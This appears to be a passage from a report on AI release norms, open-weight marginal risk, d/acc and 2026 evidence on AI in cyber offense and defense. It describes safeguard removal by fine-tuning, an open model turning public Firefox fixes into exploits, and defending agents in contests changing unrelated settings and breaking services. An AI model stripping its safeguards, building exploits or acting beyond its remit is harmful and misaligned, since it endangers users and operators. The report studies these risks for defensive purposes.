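The computing cost matters because it indicates who else could build the same system. The process is separate because judging a paper's consequences takes different expertise from judging its scientific merit. The Partnership on AI also warned against basing that decision only on the risks authors report, since authors might hide a risk if admitting it could get their paper rejected. It thought wide publication was the responsible choice for most research, and that staged release and redaction should be rare. This puts it closer to the critics than to Shevlane and Dafoe, who expected publication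 to harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

The offense-defense research had at most a modest influence on these recommendations. The white paper cites neither Garfinkel and Dafoe nor Shevlane and Dafoe, but it thanks Shevlane among the people whose feedback helped shape its ideas. The project's web page, Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, lists Shevlane and Dafoe's paper as reading and describes the paper's question as key. It also makes a similar point about social weaknesses. Someone who finds a software flaw can tell the vendor, but it is unclear whom to tell about a method for making realistic fake video, because the weakness lies in human vision.

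### Open weights and marginal risk

Staged release works only if the developer keeps control of the model. In 2022 Stability AI initially offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers. Someone leaked the model's weights, or trained parameters, 12 days later, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts. Other developers deliberately release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

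In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that open weights let more people decide how a model should behave, let scientists examine and modify it, and make the market less dependent on a few companies. They accept that developers cannot monitor an open-weight model or take it back, but argue that critics should measure its marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow.

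Their test has six steps. Here it is applied to the original fear about GPT-2, that people would use it to mass-produce fake news:

1. *Identify the threat.* A small group with some programming skill uses the model to fill websites with false political stories.
2. *Assess the existing risk.* People can already write such stories by hand, and propagandists do.
3. *Assess existing defenses.* Websites look for suspicious accounts and patterns of posting, which can give away a campaign whoever wrote the text.
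4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Readers found the best samples about as credible as real news, so writing would become cheaper. But someone still had to pick those samples, keep the stories on message and get people to read them.
5. *Ask how easily society can defend against the added risk.* Detectors work fairly well on long passages, but they produce false alarms and attackers can evade them.
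6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Nobody could see what skilled groups were doing, and later models would need less human help.

On this evidence, releasing GPT-2 in November 2019 added little risk. This could be different for a current model, because the fourth step relied on GPT-2 needing human labor. Kapoor and colleagues also applied their test to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps, so the evidence was too limited to show whether there was a marginal risk.

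Developers who apply the test one release at a time can overlook cumulative risk. Each open-weight model adds to the existing risk against which people judge the next one. If ten releases each raise the expected harm by 5%, each may look acceptable, but together they raise it by 63%. Developers would see this total increase if they followed Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a policy for the whole field.

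### What nobody can take back

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, including Garfinkel, emphasizes that developers have less control over open-weight models after release. If someone discovers a dangerous use of a hosted model, the developer can block that use for everyone. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further. Seger and colleagues thought that open release had mostly been beneficial so far, but that the risks might soon outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models. They recommended looking for other ways to get those benefits, including staged release and structured access.

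The value of waiting depends partly on how soon an open-weight model of similar ability will appear anyway. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That is not much time for defenders to prepare. But an average across many benchmarks may hide a longer delay in the particular dangerous skill that matters for a release decision.

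Researchers have made some progress on safeguards that last. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of text, far better than models given safeguards after training. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The method will also probably work less well for hacking, because writing ordinary software requires much of the same knowledge.

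OpenAI took a different approach in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. The resulting model remained weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, but in biology it may have slightly surpassed existing open-weight models. This is a much better test of marginal risk than watching forums, but it measures what attackers could do with 2025 methods, and the weights will still be available when better methods exist.

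### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, focused on the earlier choice of which technologies to develop. Fortune (2023) reported that his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) was a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wanted people to speed up the kinds that favor defense. He called this d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d", as Unchained quotes him, stands for defensive, decentralized or differential.

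Buterin described four kinds of defense. The first is physical infrastructure that keeps working through wars and disasters, such as satellite internet and local power supplies. The second is protection against disease, including vaccines, air filters, ultraviolet light that kills germs, and wastewater tests that find new viruses. The third is computer security, where he emphasized cryptography and secure hardware. The fourth is defense against false information, such as Community Notes, a system on the social network X that shows a correction when users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. He separated the last two because people usually agree on who the attacker is when someone steals a password, but often disagree when someone posts a political claim.

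The category of defensive technology has since broadened. A one-day summit in November 2024, which ended with a panel by Buterin, Hanson and Dourado (2024), *d/acc closing panel*, also covered brain technology, longer lifespans and decentralized AI. Longer lifespans may be desirable, but it is unclear how they would defend against an attack.

Buterin wants defense to be decentralized because he distrusts anyone powerful enough to protect everybody. He objected that both sides of the AI debate had plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". An air filter and a government system that tracks everyone's contacts can each slow an epidemic, but the government can also use the tracking system to find its opponents. He cited Switzerland as a place where mountains made conquest difficult and helped people govern themselves.

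Many of these defenses are public goods, which help people who have not paid for them, so companies have little reason to develop them. One of the methods Buterin supports is quadratic funding, in which a shared fund adds to private donations. For donations c₁ to cₙ, a project receives in total

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people each give $1, the project gets $10,000, of which the fund pays $9,900, but if one person gives $100, the project gets only that $100. The formula rewards broad support, but it favors popular projects over obscure ones that may matter more, and people can exploit it by splitting a donation among fake accounts. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin proposed "deep funding" to reduce the bias toward popular projects. People or AI systems estimate how much credit for each project belongs to the work it builds on, and a human jury checks a sample of the estimates.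 Some private money has followed too. 80,000 Hours introduced its interview with Buterin by promoting a def/acc program for founders of defensive startups.

With d/acc, Buterin wants to change which technologies people build, which would change the contest success function itself. In the two Oxford papers, Garfinkel and Dafoe mostly kept the technology the same and varied how much each side invests, while Shevlane and Dafoe varied what researchers disclose. D/acc also depends on investment and disclosure, because a defensive tool does little until enough people install it, and publishing its design may help attackers get around it.

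### When defensive tools help attackers

One objection to d/acc is that many defensive tools also help attackers. This is a strong objection to programs that find software flaws, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. It is weaker for detectors of machine-written text, which an attacker can use only to improve text that another program wrote. It barely applies to air filters, which are useless for attacking a city.

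"Differential" acceleration allows for tools that also help attackers, as long as they help defenders more. This standard is reasonable, but someone has to judge whether a tool meets it, and the answer can change with circumstances. A program that finds software flaws may favor defenders if they install fixes within a day, but attackers if fixes take months.

In his 2025 follow-up, Buterin accepted that speeding up defense might not be enough if AI advanced very quickly, and that the world might also have to slow down dangerous technology. According to Coinlive, he proposed making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and putting a "soft pause" on industrial-scale computing hardware. He suggested that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need regular signatures from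 several international bodies to keep running. The bodies would have to approve all the chips or none, so they could not favor one country or company.

These measures answer the objection only by giving up some of the decentralization that made d/acc attractive. The all-or-nothing rule limits how the international bodies could abuse their power, but they could still switch off most of the world's AI. A pause would also take large-scale computing away from defenders, including those using AI to find and fix flaws in their own software.

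## Evidence from cybersecurity: whom AI has helped so far

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is one of the defenders now using AI this way. It believes defenders will soon be able to find every flaw, which would meet Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition for a decisive defensive advantage. Others doubt that defenders will run out of flaws to find, that fixes reach users soon enough, or that ordinary organizations can use AI as freely as the people attacking them.

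### Can defenders find every flaw?

Early in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks searching Firefox's code. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, it scanned nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 of these as security flaws and rated 14 of them high severity. According to Anthropic, that was about a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. In April, Firefox 150 fixed another 271 flaws, which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported 81 more, which an OpenAI model found and Mozilla rated high severity.

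Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Attackers used to benefit from flaws that only a skilled person could find, because they could spend months looking for the one they needed, while defenders couldn't spend months on every flaw. This advantage disappears if a machine can find whatever a skilled person can. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people could find but the AI model Mythos could not. It had also seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so it doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds. However, Mozilla warns that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws may multiply as fast as tools can find them.

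Some evidence suggests that AI finds the same flaws as skilled attackers, which favors the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Mozilla fixed a flaw found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest for breaking into software. Entrants then withdrew five of the six Firefox entries. They may have had other reasons, but if several were relying on that flaw, they had found it without OpenAI's help.

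The drop from 271 flaws to 81 is not good evidence that Firefox is running out of them, because different models searched different versions of the browser and nobody held the effort constant. A search that found 81 flaws could have caught 30% of 270 or 10% of 810. The jump from 22 to 271 is not good evidence that the number of flaws was growing either, since Mythos was a stronger model than Opus 4.6.

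Mozilla's official advisories don't settle the question either. The advisory for Firefox 150 has only 41 entries, because some entries cover several flaws. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla has since begun individually listing the memory-safety flaws it finds itself. They warn that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to list flaws they discover internally. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reported 167 security fixes in October's Firefox 159, but this may not be comparable with the 41 entries for Firefox 150 in April.

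A better test would run the same model with the same effort on successive versions of Firefox, and separate recently introduced flaws from old ones. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a flaw in its Chrome browser that had survived for more than 13 years. Fixes surge while programmers clear the backlog of old flaws, then fall to a level that depends on how many new flaws they add.

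Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this process. Software has a pool of U hidden flaws, and programmers add η more each week. Tools find a share λ of the pool each week, and AI multiplies that share by k. The flaws they find join a backlog, B, from which engineers can fix at most μ a week. Leaving out false reports and flaws that disappear when programmers rewrite code, the model is:

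dU/dt = η − kλU

dB/dt = kλU − min(B, μ)

In an example with invented numbers, a program has 500 hidden flaws, and programmers add 10 a week. Tools find 2% of the hidden flaws each week, also 10, and engineers can fix 15, so they keep up. Then AI makes discovery eight times faster. Tools at first find 80 flaws a week, and the backlog of flaws found but not yet fixed grows to about 320 in four months. As fewer hidden flaws remain, discoveries fall back toward 10 a week, and engineers clear the backlog about 20 months after the speedup. Around 60 hidden flaws remain because programmers keep adding more. If programmers added 16 a week, engineers who can fix only 15 would never catch up.

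In this example, Mozilla is right that AI can clear most of the pool of flaws, but the pool never empties completely. The total number of unfixed flaws falls from the start. The danger during those 20 months is that attackers with similar tools can quickly find flaws that defenders know about but have not yet fixed.

Faghani also simulated networks of 260 connected systems in which a break-in can spread. In a network with a few highly connected hubs and discovery eight times faster, doubling repair capacity brought the risk score to 0.66, while weakening the connections by 60% brought it only to 0.83. Doing both brought it to 0.62. Faghani writes in the abstract that separating systems can work better than faster repair, but these results favor faster repair. Faghani did not fit the model to real data, so it explains how repair could become the bottleneck but does not establish that it has.

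Fixing security flaws now takes up 27% of Firefox's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that relies on an unnamed foreign outlet. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, remained optimistic that his engineers could fix flaws before attackers exploited them.

Mozilla has paid engineers and free access to leading models, which many open-source projects lack. *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), by ISRG, the nonprofit behind the web encryption service Let's Encrypt, describes how the AI-written flaw reports sent to such projects have changed. Many were worthless in 2025. In 2026 they usually describe a real bug but often misstate how serious it is. Maintainers therefore have more real flaws to fix, and still have to work out which ones matter most.

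### Do fixes reach users in time?

After a defender finds a flaw, the developer still has to write a fix and release an update, and users have to install it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out these steps. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before most users have it. During this period, called the patch gap, a defender's discovery can help an attacker.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI measured how easily an attacker could exploit the gap. They gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, up to 48 hours to attack each of six Firefox releases dated from September 17 to October 26. The model could use only information that was public when each release came out. It succeeded against all six, in as little as 12 hours. The exploits would have let an attacker read files on a user's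 computer once the user opened a web page.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. But the team spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. This comes to about $17,000 for each of the six releases. An attacker would pay for the preparation only once, though, and could then share or sell the result.

Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. They expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. They also spent about $100,000 on Chrome, but GLM 5.3 failed against it. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

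They also state that they make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between offense and defense. That is right, because their experiment measured what an attack costs but not what the same model could save defenders. The experiment is more informative about marginal risk. Such attacks used to require considerable expertise or access to restricted models, but GLM 5.3 is available to anyone, and no provider's safeguards blocked the work.

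Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Mozilla already hides the details of many security bugs until most users have updated, and it has released new versions faster since September. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. But if a fix becomes public just after an update, attackers may have nearly a week to use it, and GLM 5.3 needed less than two days. Keeping all the code secret would help less than it used to, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out fixes from finished Windows programs.

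In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, leaked early. Researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's October article *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, and PHP's developers released fixes on October 21. A US government agency urged organizations to install them immediately, EconoTimes reported. Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's December article *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

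By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation. Defenders seem to have avoided the most serious harm, but the disruption to their websites was also harmful, and a count of successful attacks leaves it out.

### Can defenders use AI as freely as attackers?

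Mozilla can test a fix before sending it to users, but most organizations have to defend systems that are already running. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 21, 2026) that this limits how they can use AI. His post opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political.

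In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) sets out the argument that automated tools suit attackers because they do well when success is clear, and an attack either works or it doesn't. Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet network may be secure or may not have attracted an attacker yet. Mistakes are also worse for defenders, because a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system they are trying to protect, while a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

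Chismon still sees uses for AI in defense. Organizations can start with low-risk tasks, such as summarizing reports of new threats, and judge riskier ones by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The NCSC is developing Cyber Shield, a program that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. But he thinks the problem of making such agents safe enough to act on their own is still unsolved.

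His argument is strong for changes to live systems but much weaker for searching source code, where defenders can confirm a flaw as clearly as attackers can and discard a bad fix before release. Mozilla's success came from searching source code, so it doesn't refute his argument.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested attack and defense directly, in 23 live contests. Two teams each received an identical vulnerable machine and had 15 minutes to protect it while trying to break into the other team's. Each team ran one attacking agent and one defending agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4. This gave 46 results for each role:

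| Result | Number of teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept the attacker out throughout | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when fixing one flaw counted as success, but there was no significant difference when defenders also had to keep services running. Balassone and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that AI inherently favors attackers, but the sample is too small to establish that the two sides are equal. Under the stricter definition of success, the 95% confidence interval extends from a 14-point advantage for defenders to a 22-point advantage for attackers.

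The fall from 54% to 24% supports Chismon's point about mistakes, because defending agents often changed settings unrelated to any flaw and disrupted services. The contests were short and used a 2025 model. Defenders began with full administrator access, while attackers had only the other machine's network address. Some of the researchers work for the company that develops the agent software they tested.

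Many organizations are far less prepared than a team that starts work the moment an attack begins. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone call companies that neglect security and depend on old software "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Some businesses without a policy may still update quickly, because many devices update automatically. But a business that takes the full two weeks could be exposed for 12 days or more if attackers can work out an attack from a published fix within two days.

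Murphy and Stone think this neglect was often a reasonable gamble, because skilled attackers were scarce and many companies weren't worth their time. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of earning $50,000, for an expected return of $5,000. It loses money on average if the skilled labor costs $10,000, but it becomes profitable if AI can do the work for $1,000. The company is now worth attacking, even though its defenses haven't changed. Murphy and Stone expect many of these companies to spend more on security only after attackers have done substantial damage. This was a forecast they made in 2025, based on surveys and economic reasoning.

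### Attacks in 2026

For much of 2026, defenders reported a surge in fixes but no matching surge in attacks. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyberattacks and defense within months. On September 22 Martin wrote that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but that cyberattacks had not yet risen comparably. This was a journalist's summary, not a finding by the NCSC.

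Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in October alone, but as of November 3 experts had still not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, nevertheless warned that a sharp rise in incidents was a real prospect in the coming months.

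On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks starting in September. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier reports, because agencies can take weeks to learn of incidents and work out how attackers carried them out. The earlier reports also compared exploitation with the surge in newly found flaws, while the November statement concerned attacks that used AI. Some of those may have replaced attacks that people would have made by hand, and "a marked rise" doesn't show how much total harm has increased.

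The attackers used AI agents built on software designed for authorized security testing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, links one such tool, Artex, to a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the agency as saying that some services went down and some attackers gained a foothold for further activity.

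The NCSC emphasized that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent because attackers could combine these tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The agents are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. The agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

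These attacks are better evidence for Murphy and Stone's forecast than they are a test of Mozilla's claim. An attacker who can get in with a forgotten key doesn't need a zero-day, so fixing every flaw in Firefox would not have stopped these attacks. The use of open models supports caution about releasing weights, but the resale of access shows that the controls structured access depends on also failed.
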